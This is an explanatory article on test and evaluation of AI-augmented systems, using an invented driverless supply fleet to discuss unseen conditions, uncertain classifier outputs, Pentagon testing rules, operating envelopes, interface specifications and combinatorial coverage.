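# Testing AI-augmented systems in unseen conditions and with uncertain subsystem outputs

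## Why testing normal operation is not enough

An AI-augmented system is a system of hardware, software and people in which at least one part is an AI model. Examples include a driverless truck and a hospital department where software sorts X-rays for a radiologist. Official documents often use the term "AI-enabled system", which the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines broadly enough to include any tool that runs even partly on AI. The AI subsystem is the part that contains the model and passes on its output. A downstream component is any program or person that acts on that output.

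Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. Engineers have traditionally split this work into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, which takes place during design, engineers test components, then subsystems, then the assembled product, and check each against its technical specification. In operational testing, people like the eventual users try the system in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange, to see whether it does its job. For example, a truck that meets every specification can still fail operationally because its crew cannot load it in the dark.

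In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee reviewed how the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) had run these two phases strictly one after the other for some 70 years. The committee thought this sequence had worked well for aircraft but failed for AI. It was certain that deployed models would meet conditions missing from their training data, and it found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the research and found plenty on testing a model by itself but little on testing it as part of a larger system. Official guidance has since followed, but unseen conditions and integration still cause difficulties.

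### An invented fleet

In this example, the fleet of 50 driverless supply vehicles and all its figures are invented. Each vehicle carries a camera and an image classifier, which is the AI subsystem. For every obstacle, the classifier reports a type (rock, bush, vehicle, person) and a confidence between 0 and 1. A route planner, the downstream component, uses both to choose an action. It drives through bushes, steers round rocks and stops for people. The fleet meets 1,000 obstacles a week, 980 in surroundings that resemble the training images and 20 (2%) in unseen conditions such as dust storms.

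An unseen condition is a situation, or a combination of circumstances, missing from the data the developers used to train and tune the AI subsystem. It may be well inside the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the system has to work. These vehicles have to work in dust, for example, but the developers had no images of it. A combination can be unseen even if each part of it is in the data, as when a team has images of dusty days and clear nights but none of a dusty night. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions at billions to trillions, so no team will collect data on them all.

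### What a held-out score measures

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the first, tune its settings on the second, and hold out the third until training is over. A high score on the held-out part shows that the model has done more than memorise its training images. But all three parts commonly come from the same cameras, roads and months, so the score estimates accuracy only on further images collected under those conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) notes that the performance of deep learning depends heavily on test data following the same distribution as the training data. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it differs in kind or frequency from the training data, and the held-out score does not guarantee accuracy on such inputs.

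A system's score on familiar kinds of data can overstate how well it handles unfamiliar ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are texts written to make a language model misbehave. It measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly picked malicious prompt above a randomly picked harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out texts from the same sources as its training data, but 0.912 on texts whose whole source was left out of training. It therefore misranked 88 pairs in 1,000 instead of 3. The comparison is a little rough because the first score covers only the six datasets that came with an official test split. Every model tested showed a gap in the same direction, though the size of the drop for malicious text doesn't indicate how large it would be for boulders.

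A hypothetical case in the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems shows how such a gap can arise. A vision component might learn to trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. On roads where nearly everything of that red is a stop sign, this flaw causes almost no errors, and test images from those roads will not expose it, but a street with red awnings will. The Department's manual therefore requires testers to keep a test set that is independent of the developers and includes out-of-distribution samples.

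### Average and worst case

A team that looks only at the overall score can miss failures in unseen conditions, even after adding some dust images to the test set. If the fleet's classifier is right about all 980 obstacles in familiar conditions during a week and wrong about all 20 in unseen ones, its accuracy for that week is still 98%.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that systems built on machine learning will typically need separate tests of average and worst-case performance, partly because interpolating between test points is less reliable for them. Testers of physical systems measure at points spread over the operating conditions and interpolate between them. This works because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly inside its envelope and testers know where the exceptions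 are. They know from physics to expect trouble near Mach 1, and from human factors research that two-way voice communication degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, there is no theory for predicting where such abrupt changes occur. A very small change in the input can flip the output, which engineers call brittleness. The bad regions may also be scattered through the middle of the operating conditions rather than at the edges, in which case interpolation makes the system look more predictable than it is.

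The guidebook suggests that a traditional spread of test points may be enough to assess average performance. For the worst case, it recommends sequential red-teaming, in which testers use the result of each test to choose a next one that is more likely to cause a failure. For the supply vehicles, an average-case test might sample light, medium and heavy dust at fixed times of day. A worst-case search would start from the image on which the classifier performed worst, then change the sun's position, the camera angle and the ground colour until the classifier labelled a boulder as a bush.

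Improving one of these two kinds of performance can worsen the other. Developers of models that predict numbers can train them to avoid outputs that the guidebook calls "wildly wrong", even if this makes the average error somewhat larger. A buyer who compares only average error would rank such a model below a more dangerous one.

Worst-case searching also has limits. It finds failures without showing how often they will occur, and finding no failures does not prove that none exist. Some failures will occur only in circumstances so rare that the risk is tolerable, as the Department of Defense acknowledges, while others will occur when the mission most depends on the model. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the mission, which must come from average-case tests and users.

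### A sound classifier in an unsafe vehicle

A vehicle can be unsafe even when its classifier is correct. The classifier might correctly report "person, 0.91" but half a second too late for the planner to brake. Or the planner might read the type but ignore the confidence, and so treat a guess as a certainty. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on a set of images would reveal neither fault. One risk of poor integration testing, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, is that subsystems that appear to perform well separately turn out to be ineffective or inconsistent together.

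The same guidebook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding such faults that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw a diagram of which part commands which. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, is given when it should not be, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts too long or too short a time. Any of these can happen without a part breaking. In one case study, a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human may not have been so safe. Fifty is a large number of issues to find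 after the official checks, but this is a single case and the method's results vary with the skill of the analysts, so the figure doesn't measure what the usual processes miss in general.

A component can also be optimized for the wrong objective. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the hypothetical example of a chemical weapons detector whose makers are paid for catching every attack. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that false alarms increase, possibly until the detector is useless on a real mission. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, writes more generally that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance. An action that is cautious for one vehicle, such as stopping, can also block a street when many vehicles do it together, as driverless taxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December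 2025.

For these reasons, the guidebook distinguishes model robustness from system robustness. Engineers can measure a model's robustness by altering its inputs slightly and comparing the outputs. A system is robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission, which depends on how its parts and people interact.

### Two questions, four cells

The condition may be familiar or unseen, and in either case the result may be confident or uncertain. A result is uncertain if it is low in confidence, ambiguous between types, late, missing or an explicit refusal to answer. It is also uncertain if it keeps changing, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian it was about to hit.

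It is tempting to run the two together, on the theory that a model will be unsure whenever it meets something strange. Sometimes it is. The invented fleet has an example for each combination:

| | Confident result | Uncertain result |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar condition** | A boulder at noon in clear air. Output: rock, 0.97. The planner steers round it. | An object at dusk, half hidden by a bank. Output: rock 0.48, bush 0.45. The planner slows down until the camera has a better view. |
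| **Unseen condition** | A boulder in a dust storm, coated in dust. Output: bush, 0.96. The planner drives into it. | A brown shape in a dust storm. Output: rock 0.36, bush 0.33, vehicle 0.31. The planner stops. |

The boulder at noon is an example of normal operation. The classifier will make mistakes there too, at a rate the held-out score estimates reasonably well. The object at dusk and the brown shape both test the planner, but engineers can run this test without waiting for dusk or dust. They can insert an uncertain output at the interface between the classifier and the planner in clear daylight and observe what the vehicle does. This shows how the vehicle responds to uncertain outputs, but not how often the classifier reports uncertainty when it should.

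The dust-coated boulder is a different case, because every part after the classifier works as designed and the vehicle still hits the rock. Uncertainty handling needs a trigger, such as low confidence, two types with similar scores or a missing output, and "bush, 0.96" provides none. A more careful planner, a better way of stopping or a more alert human operator would therefore not help. The team could raise the confidence that the planner demands, but to catch this boulder the planner would have to treat 0.96 as doubtful. At that setting, the 0.97 boulder at noon would pass by only 0.01, and the fleet would hesitate at many other obstacles on clear days.

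Many of a classifier's confident answers in unseen conditions will be right, but its confidence does not separate them from the wrong ones. The system needs another way to tell them apart. This could be a second sensor or a monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the planner should rely on the classifier's output. The Department of Defense suggests that such a component check, among other things, whether the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during learning. The classifier's stated confidence is a poor indicator of this.

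### Noise and missing knowledge

Some of a model's uncertainty comes from noise in the input (aleatoric uncertainty) and some from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Uncertainty about the half-hidden object at dusk is mostly aleatoric, because the image fits a rock about as well as it fits a bush, and even a classifier with perfect knowledge of such images would be uncertain. Uncertainty about the boulder in the dust is mostly epistemic. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more data of the same kind should reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced by measuring something more, for instance by adding radar to the camera.

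The usual summary is therefore that more data reduces lack of knowledge and leaves noise alone. For unseen conditions this is too generous, as Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a very small example. Someone tosses a coin once and hides the result, J. There are two places to make observations. At the first, every observation is a fresh coin toss that has nothing to do with J. At the second, every observation simply shows J. All the training data D come from the first place, and the task is to predict an observation Y at the second. The standard formula splits the total uncertainty about Y into noise and lack of knowledge:

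H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The noise term, H(Y | J, D), is zero, because anyone who knew J could predict Y perfectly. The knowledge term, I(J; Y | D), is one bit. It stays there after ten or ten million observations at the first place, but a single observation at the second place reduces it to zero.

More of the same data thus removes only part of the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and removing the rest requires data from elsewhere. Another million photographs taken in clear air may not make the classifier any better at recognizing boulders in dust. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does, because real images are less tidy than coins, and pictures of fog probably teach a classifier something about dust. Young also works out the case in between, where a small share of the ordinary data comes from the new condition. The uncertainty then does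 fall, but the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one in a hundred of the fleet's 20 weekly unseen encounters took place in dust at night, the vehicles would record one about every five weeks. A team in that position does better to photograph boulders on dusty nights itself.

The team also cannot count on the models' outputs to reveal missing knowledge. A common way to estimate missing knowledge is to train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. Young proves that under some kinds of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In the experiments, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value did not change. Young also analyses networks trained once on a fixed dataset, which is closer to how engineers would build an obstacle classifier. In that analysis, the disagreement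 reflects the random values from which training started and can be too high or too low. Five classifiers may therefore all answer "bush" for an obstacle they have not learned to recognise.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and rejects the two-way split as too coarse for the ways researchers use it. It advises treating a model's uncertainty and its measured performance as separate, and checking predictions against the outside world. For the supply vehicles, that means testing on images of real obstacles in real dust, with the correct type recorded for each obstacle.

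## Writing requirements for unfamiliar conditions and uncertain results

A team can count the classifier's mistakes using photographs of real boulders in real dust, but the count doesn't determine what the vehicle should do when the classifier's output is uncertain, or how thick the dust may get before the vehicle has to stop. Someone has to write these requirements before testing starts, because testers can only judge behaviour against a stated standard. Official documents help only in part, because they mostly list what testers must examine and leave the required behaviour to whoever buys or builds the system.

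### The Pentagon's manual

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on testing AI, took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing across the US military. It requires a fourth dataset in addition to the usual sets for training, tuning and final testing. Developers share the final testing set with the testers, but the testers keep the fourth, called the independent test dataset, to themselves. It must not contain any items from the other three. It has to represent real operations, mix familiar material with out-of-distribution examples, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the supply vehicles, erroneous inputs might include frames from a camera with a cracked lens or partly transmitted images.

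The manual gives no proportions, so a test set with one foggy picture would arguably comply. Copying the fleet's natural mix doesn't help much, since only 2% of its obstacles come from unseen conditions, and few if any of those from dust at night. A team therefore has to write its own minimum for each condition into the test plan, along with a way to measure how much of the envelope the test set covers.

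Test plans must also account for anything in the environment that may push the system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds", which assumes that someone has quantified those bounds. The manual tells planners to do this by prioritizing test cases within the performance envelope, so on a literal reading, a program could stop testing at the edge. But the manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including after it has left its expected envelope, and they can't do that without taking the system outside the envelope, at least in simulation. It makes more sense to read the manual as requiring tests beyond the edge, and a program that wants this requirement should put it in its own plan.

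Whether an operator can predict the vehicle's behaviour is a question for the design as well as the test. Suppose an operator sees on a screen that the dust is thickening and that the classifier's output is split between two types. If the vehicle's behaviour follows a short written table, the operator can learn the table and know what the vehicle will do next, which isn't possible when a neural network determines the behaviour.

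Test organizations must also support ways for a fielded system to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode when it performs badly. They are supposed to help shape the purchase contract so that it gives them access to the training data, software emulations and interface control documents, which describe what one component sends to another. If testers ask for these only after the contract is signed, the supplier may not be obliged to provide them.

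The US military's operational test manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI and "other advanced types" until testing procedures for them mature. Oddly, its examples of what may push a system out of bounds include hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. The exclusion has become more important since 2024 because the military is hurrying to adopt generative AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum that sets up a project to give staff generative AI at all classification levels and calls for new models within 30 days of their public release.

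The manual was still unchanged in the summer of 2026. The Department, which took the name Department of War in late 2025, lists it with its 2024 date and no change number in *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as late as 10 July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no successor to the broader test policy on which the manual is based.

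Pentagon AI policy will probably change, so a contract that cites the manual should cite it by date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress has ordered a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including testing procedures. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI office plans to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy.

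### Civil catalogues and law

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a civil catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, written for developers and auditors. Under reliability, it treats intercepting errors and estimating uncertainty as separate risk areas, a distinction the military manual leaves implicit. Each area has its own objectives, criteria and measures, and both are separate from robustness.

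Separating the two areas is useful because a system can handle one well and the other badly. A classifier may report its uncertainty accurately to a planner that doesn't use it. A crude check, such as a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, may catch mistakes without any estimate of uncertainty. A team that merges the two areas may rely on confidence scores to catch mistakes made with high confidence, such as the dust-coated boulder. For both areas, the catalogue includes measures for the surrounding application as well as the AI component, so a developer can't meet the requirements in either area by improving the model alone.

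Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule, which requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The means it lists include backup and fail-safe plans. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this rule to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so suppliers need to check the current text for the date that applies. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems, and it affects ordinary road vehicles mainly through their separate type-approval law.

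The standards bodies ISO and IEC have also published guidance, including a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems (29119-11) and a series on the robustness of neural networks (24029). These documents are general by design, so they don't specify what a planner should do with an output such as "rock 0.48, bush 0.45".

### Drawing the operating envelope

"The vehicle shall operate in dust" is a poor requirement, because dust ranges from a haze to a brown wall. A better one uses a factor that the vehicle can measure while driving and a tester can measure on the ground. Visibility in metres will do for the invented fleet. The team can then divide the range into regions and state what the vehicle does in each:

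| Region | Visibility | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | 40 m or more | Continue, at up to 10 metres per second |
| **Edge** | 20 m to just under 40 m | Degrade: drive at no more than 5 metres per second |
| **Outside** | Under 20 m | Stop, and hand over to a remote operator if the stop lasts more than 60 seconds |

The vehicle stops before it hands over control because an operator who takes over a moving vehicle in thick dust has only seconds to understand the scene. The operator may be looking through the same camera the vehicle uses. A handover helps only if the operator has information the vehicle lacks, or has the authority to send help or change the route.

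The speeds follow from the braking distance. If the camera first sees an obstacle at distance d, the vehicle travels at speed v, the brakes slow it at rate a, and it must come to rest at least m short of the obstacle, then the time left before the brakes have to bite is

t = (d − v²/2a − m) / v

If a is 4 metres per second squared, which is plausible on gravel, and m is 5 metres, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to brake. With 40 metres of visibility, the system has 2.25 seconds to decide, but with 20 metres it has only 0.25 seconds. Halving the speed at 20 metres of visibility raises this to about 2.4 seconds, which is why the edge region has a lower limit.

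By the same calculation, wet clay that halves the braking rate cuts the 2.25 seconds in clear air to 1 second, so the envelope specification needs a line for ground grip. It also needs lines for light and slope. The worst factor can decide the region unless several factors are near their limits at once. Moderate dust and dusk each put a vehicle at the edge, so the team should count the two together as outside until someone has tested the combination.

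The calculation also assumes that the camera detects an obstacle as soon as the air is clear enough to see it, which may not be true for a low brown boulder on brown ground. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends documenting such assumed constraints in requirements. Designers of conventional equipment could leave many of them unstated because a human driver would account for them.

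Even a carefully defined envelope can be wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest warning the user when a system nears the edge of its envelope, or designing the system for a somewhat wider range of conditions than it is expected to meet. They concede that a system may have trouble detecting the edge, and they call validating such envelopes an open research question.

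The regions also describe only the weather and ignore the training data. A dust storm with 45 metres of visibility is inside the envelope, although the developers have no images of one. If the team reads the table literally, the vehicle will drive through that storm at full speed, misclassifying boulders as bushes. The requirement should therefore count a combination of conditions as inside the envelope only after the team has tested it. Until then, the vehicle treats any dust as part of the edge region and drives at half speed, so if it still hits a boulder, the collision has a quarter of the energy.

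### The interface specification

The envelope defines where the vehicle may drive. An interface specification defines what passes between the classifier and the planner, and what the planner must do with it. The specification must begin with the message format. For the invented fleet, each message contains the time at which the camera took the image, the position of any obstacle, the confidence for every obstacle type, and a status field that lets the classifier abstain. The classifier sends ten messages a second, even when nothing is ahead. If it sent messages only for obstacles, the planner couldn't determine whether the road was empty or the classifier had crashed.

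The team then lists every form that an uncertain result can take:

| Form | Definition | Required response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | Leading type under 0.80, and more than 0.10 ahead of the next | Slow to 5 metres per second and look again; stop if still unresolved | Start slowing 0.2 s after the message; order the stop by 2.0 s |
| **Two candidates** | Two types within 0.10 of each other at the top | As for low confidence | As for low confidence |
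| **Three or more candidates** | Three or more types within 0.10 of the leader | Stop | Brakes on 0.2 s after the message |
| **Changing labels** | Leading type changes at least twice in one second | Act on the most cautious label from that second | 0.2 s after the second change |
| **Refusal** | Status field reads "cannot classify" | Stop and call an operator | Brakes on 0.2 s after the message |
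| **Missing** | No message for 0.3 s | Stop and report a fault | Brakes on 0.2 s later |
| **Late** | Image more than 0.5 s old when the message arrives | Obey it if it calls for a stop; otherwise ignore it and slow down | 0.2 s after the message |

The system should still brake when a report of a person arrives late, but it should not keep going on the basis of a late report of a bush, because failing to brake for a person does more harm than braking unnecessarily.

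The 2.0 seconds start when the camera takes the first image of the obstacle. If the planner started its clock when the message arrived, a slow classifier would use up braking distance without anyone noticing. Adding 0.2 seconds for the brakes gives 2.2 seconds, just inside the 2.25 available in clear air. The team also has to check each limit in every region. A four-second limit would look fine in clear air, because a vehicle that slows down promptly still stops comfortably short of the obstacle. But at 20 metres of visibility and 5 metres per second, the vehicle would reach the obstacle just as the limit expired.

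Fixed limits can make a system unstable when a value hovers near them. Larwood and colleagues include stability, the opposite of brittleness, in a set of questions for analysts to ask about any AI output. Their example is a display that turns green above 50% and red below it, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50%. The 0.80 limit and the 40-metre line between the regions have the same weakness. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a different limit for each direction. For example, the vehicle might slow down when visibility drops below 40 metres, but speed up again only after visibility has stayed above 45 metres for half a minute. Larwood and colleagues also point out that a component with hysteresis can damp the instability of the one before it, while two unstable components in a row may amplify it.

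When the downstream component is a person, the specification has to cover more forms of output. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical decision aid for air traffic control that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. They drew on an incident in December 2023, in which an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Their failure table includes a recommendation that keeps changing, one that the controller can't understand, and one that takes too long to think through, though each can be correct. After a few of these, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations or may follow them without understanding them. An interface specification for a human reader therefore needs a row for "not understood in time", with a limit in seconds.

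### Finding the missing rows

The table's rows came from asking how a message can be uncertain, so the table may be less complete than it looks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that found 50 further issues in the uncrewed aircraft, starts instead with the harm. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described the method in a 2018 handbook. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, and then draw the diagram of commands. Once they find an unsafe command, they work out how the controller could come to give it.

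For the supply vehicles, the losses include an injured person, a wrecked vehicle and undelivered supplies. The planner is the controller. It can command a vehicle to drive through, steer around, slow down or stop, and the classifier's messages are its feedback about the world. For each unsafe command, the analysts ask which messages could lead the planner to give it, then look for a row that would prevent it.

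The planner might drive through the obstacle after receiving the message "bush 0.85, person 0.12". Since 0.85 is above the limit, the planner treats the result as confident. No row in the table then applies, because the rows are based only on the classifier's confidence and not on what the vehicle might hit. But a 12% chance that the obstacle is a person is reason enough to stop.

Steering round an obstacle is unsafe if the manoeuvre ends too soon. For example, the label may change to "bush" after the vehicle has begun to steer round a rock. A single change does not trigger the row on changing labels, so the planner straightens the vehicle's course and the vehicle hits the rock. The vehicle should finish the manoeuvre unless another obstacle appears in its new path.

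A system can meet every time limit and still stop too late. If the planner treats each new label as a new obstacle, the timer restarts whenever the classifier changes the label, and the two seconds never run out. A requirement can prevent this by tying the timer to the obstacle's position instead of its label.

Stopping can also cause problems when it lasts too long or when many vehicles do it at once. A single vehicle that halts in a dust storm is behaving correctly, but if 30 of the 50 vehicles halt in the same storm, they may block the only track, and their operators get 30 calls at once. No message to any single planner would show this problem, so the requirement has to apply to the whole fleet.

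The case of the dust-coated boulder also appears, described as driving through when the obstacle is a rock. The message about the boulder contains nothing that could trigger a row, so the analysts have to add a new input, such as a flag from a monitor.

The additions look like this:

| Situation | Required response |
|---|---|
| "Person" at 0.10 or more, whatever the leading type | Stop |
| Label changes once while the vehicle is steering round an obstacle | Finish the manoeuvre |
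| Label changes but the obstacle stays in the same place | Keep the original clock running |
| Monitor flags the image as unfamiliar | Slow to 5 metres per second and treat "bush" as "rock" |
| More vehicles have stopped than the operators can attend to | Hold back vehicles that have not yet entered the storm |

A last row that maps every unlisted message to a stop is worth having, but it would have caught none of these five. In each of them, the planner receives messages that look normal or already match a row, and it follows the table.

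Going through the commands one by one also shows that nobody has written down what the planner should do when the classifier reports "vehicle".

As the guidebook on autonomous systems warns, the method doesn't produce probabilities, so the team can't use it to determine which gaps matter most. Stopping for every 10% chance of a person might delay the fleet by a few minutes a week or make it useless. To find out which, the team needs data on how often the classifier produces such messages.

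### Requirements that a tester can check

A requirement such as "the vehicle shall handle uncertainty safely" gives a tester nothing to measure. It doesn't define uncertainty, name a response or set a time, so the buyer and the supplier could watch the same test and disagree about the result. A testable version might read:

*When the classifier reports two types within 0.10 of each other, the planner shall begin to slow the vehicle within 0.2 seconds of the message. Unless one type reaches 0.80 first, the vehicle shall come to rest at least 5 metres short of the obstacle. This applies at all permitted speeds and at any visibility of 20 metres or more.*

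A tester can insert that message at the interface (a technique called fault injection), time the response and measure the gap with a tape. The requirement is useful because a system can fail it. A separate requirement is needed to test whether the classifier's uncertainty was justified.

Overly precise requirements can cause problems. The guidebook gives the example of systems engineers specifying that a robot arm should avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. If they know little about autonomy, they may write two contradictory rules, that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. They may instead forbid contact with the objects on a list, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may remove every behaviour as untestable and leave the designer with only a high-level goal.

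The supply vehicles could have the same problem. "The vehicle shall not touch obstacles" contradicts "the vehicle shall drive through bushes". The classifier's list of types is also closed, so if a goat is on the track, the classifier will have to split its confidence among rock, bush, vehicle and person, possibly with most of it on "bush". The requirement should therefore protect anything that the vehicle can't safely drive over, whether or not the classifier has a type for it.

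The guidebook advises writers to specify what the system should do and leave open how, unless the how is itself a requirement. It also calls for clear boundaries between the autonomy software, the runtime checks on it, and fault management. A response table prescribes the planner's moves one by one, which seems to break the first rule but can reasonably be defended where operators have to be able to predict what the vehicle will do, because the moves are then requirements themselves. Where prediction doesn't matter, the team can delete the prescribed move and keep the requirement to stop 5 metres short, which is the outcome that matters for safety and can be achieved in many ways.

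Predictability needs a testable requirement too. The team could show trained operators the visibility reading and the classifier's message, ask them what the vehicle will do next, and count the correct answers. Some scenes should lie outside the envelope, because one question in the Department's manual is whether users can still predict the system there.

Finally, a vehicle that never leaves the depot would meet every safety requirement above. The guidebook recommends stating the minimum capability the mission needs, which for this fleet means a minimum for completed deliveries and a limit on needless stops. Limiting stops makes nearly every row in the tables harder to meet. The team has to set this limit and the other acceptance thresholds before the first test, when nobody yet knows which figure would let the vehicle pass.

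## Building and running tests in unseen conditions

Once the team has its requirements and thresholds, it has to choose the conditions to test in. Existing data are enough for testing in familiar conditions, but not in conditions the developers never recorded. To find these gaps, teams usually list the factors that vary in the field, divide each into a few values, and check which combinations are missing from the training images.

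### Finding the missing combinations

The supply fleet's team might start with three factors: light (day, dusk, night), surface (gravel, sand, clay) and weather (clear, rain, dust). Each of the three possible pairs of factors has nine combinations of values, which makes 27 combinations in total. The developers had no images of dust, so the training data lack the six combinations that pair dust with a kind of light or a surface. The data cover the other 21, or 78%. The six missing combinations are the first targets for testing.

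Software testers call this measure combinatorial coverage. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

CC = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that appear in the data, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values. For pairs, t is 2.

This counts every valid pair, including pairs the fleet will never meet. A second measure, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced, compares two sets of data directly. If T is the data expected in use and S is the training data, the set difference is

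SDCC = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

or the share of combinations expected in use that the training data lack. For a fleet that will meet all 27 pairs, it is 6/27, or 22%. If the same fleet goes to a desert where it never rains, the six pairs with rain drop out of the expected set and the figure rises to 6/21, or 29%, although the training images are the same. A team should therefore recalculate it for each deployment.

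A checklist of values would also have shown that dust was missing. Counting pairs becomes useful once someone tries to fill that gap. Suppose a photographer returns with 1,000 images from one dusty afternoon on gravel. Dust can now be ticked off the checklist, but pair coverage rises only to 23 of 27, because the data still lack dust at dusk, at night, on sand and on clay.

Testing every combination of all three factors would also take 27 runs (3 × 3 × 3), but nine well-chosen runs cover every pair:

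| | Gravel | Sand | Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | Clear | Rain | Dust |
| **Dusk** | Rain | Dust | Clear |
| **Night** | Dust | Clear | Rain |

Each run covers three pairs and no pair occurs twice, so no plan with fewer runs can cover every pair. The three dust runs cover all six missing pairs, so the team should drive those first. Testers call a plan that covers every pair a covering array, and it saves more runs as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, which 15 runs can cover.

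These savings depend on an assumption that *TestifAI* (2026) states explicitly, that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. Experience with ordinary software supports this assumption, but it may not hold for a classifier. The nine runs include dust at night on gravel but not on sand. If the classifier misses boulders only when all three factors combine, such as a brown rock on brown sand in dusty air at night, these runs won't reveal the failure.

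The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. If the team merges light and weather into one factor with nine values, such as "dust at night", then covering every pairing of its values with surface values takes all 27 runs, which include the failure on sand. So two teams could both report complete pair coverage, one after nine runs and the other after 27.

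### How much a coverage figure tells

Cody and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether combinations missing from the training data are harder. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network arranges the images by appearance. At each rotation, they separated images whose pairs of values all occurred in the training data from images with at least one new pair.

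| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in training data | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |

Images with a new pair were harder at every angle, so the method finds difficult test cases. But at 45 degrees the network also got half of the images without a new pair wrong, compared with 1% of upright images. Covering all the listed factors therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe to use.

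The overall share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data was a poor guide to accuracy. It stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images did rise as accuracy fell. But in early experiments without the appearance factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation, because turning a digit hardly changes its loops or its ink. A team that lists only light, surface and weather will likewise miss a problem caused by a tilted camera.

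The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes CODEX, a coverage tool developed with Pentagon funding. Researchers using it found that models' performance varied more on samples with missing combinations than on other samples. The report also notes that software testers can run any combination of inputs they choose, but testers of image classifiers have to find a picture that matches. It adds that continuous factors have to be divided into ranges, with no clear rule for where to divide them. If the supply team treats every visibility under 60 metres as "dust", one photograph at 59 metres counts as covering that whole range, even if the team never tests at 25 metres.

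A single photograph may not be enough for the model to learn from either. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a deterministic software fault shows up the first time a test contains the combination that triggers it, but models learn from repeated examples. In their pilot study, performance could rise or fall as the training data became more unbalanced, and adding more data didn't always help. The team should therefore record how many images it has of each pair, not just whether it has any.

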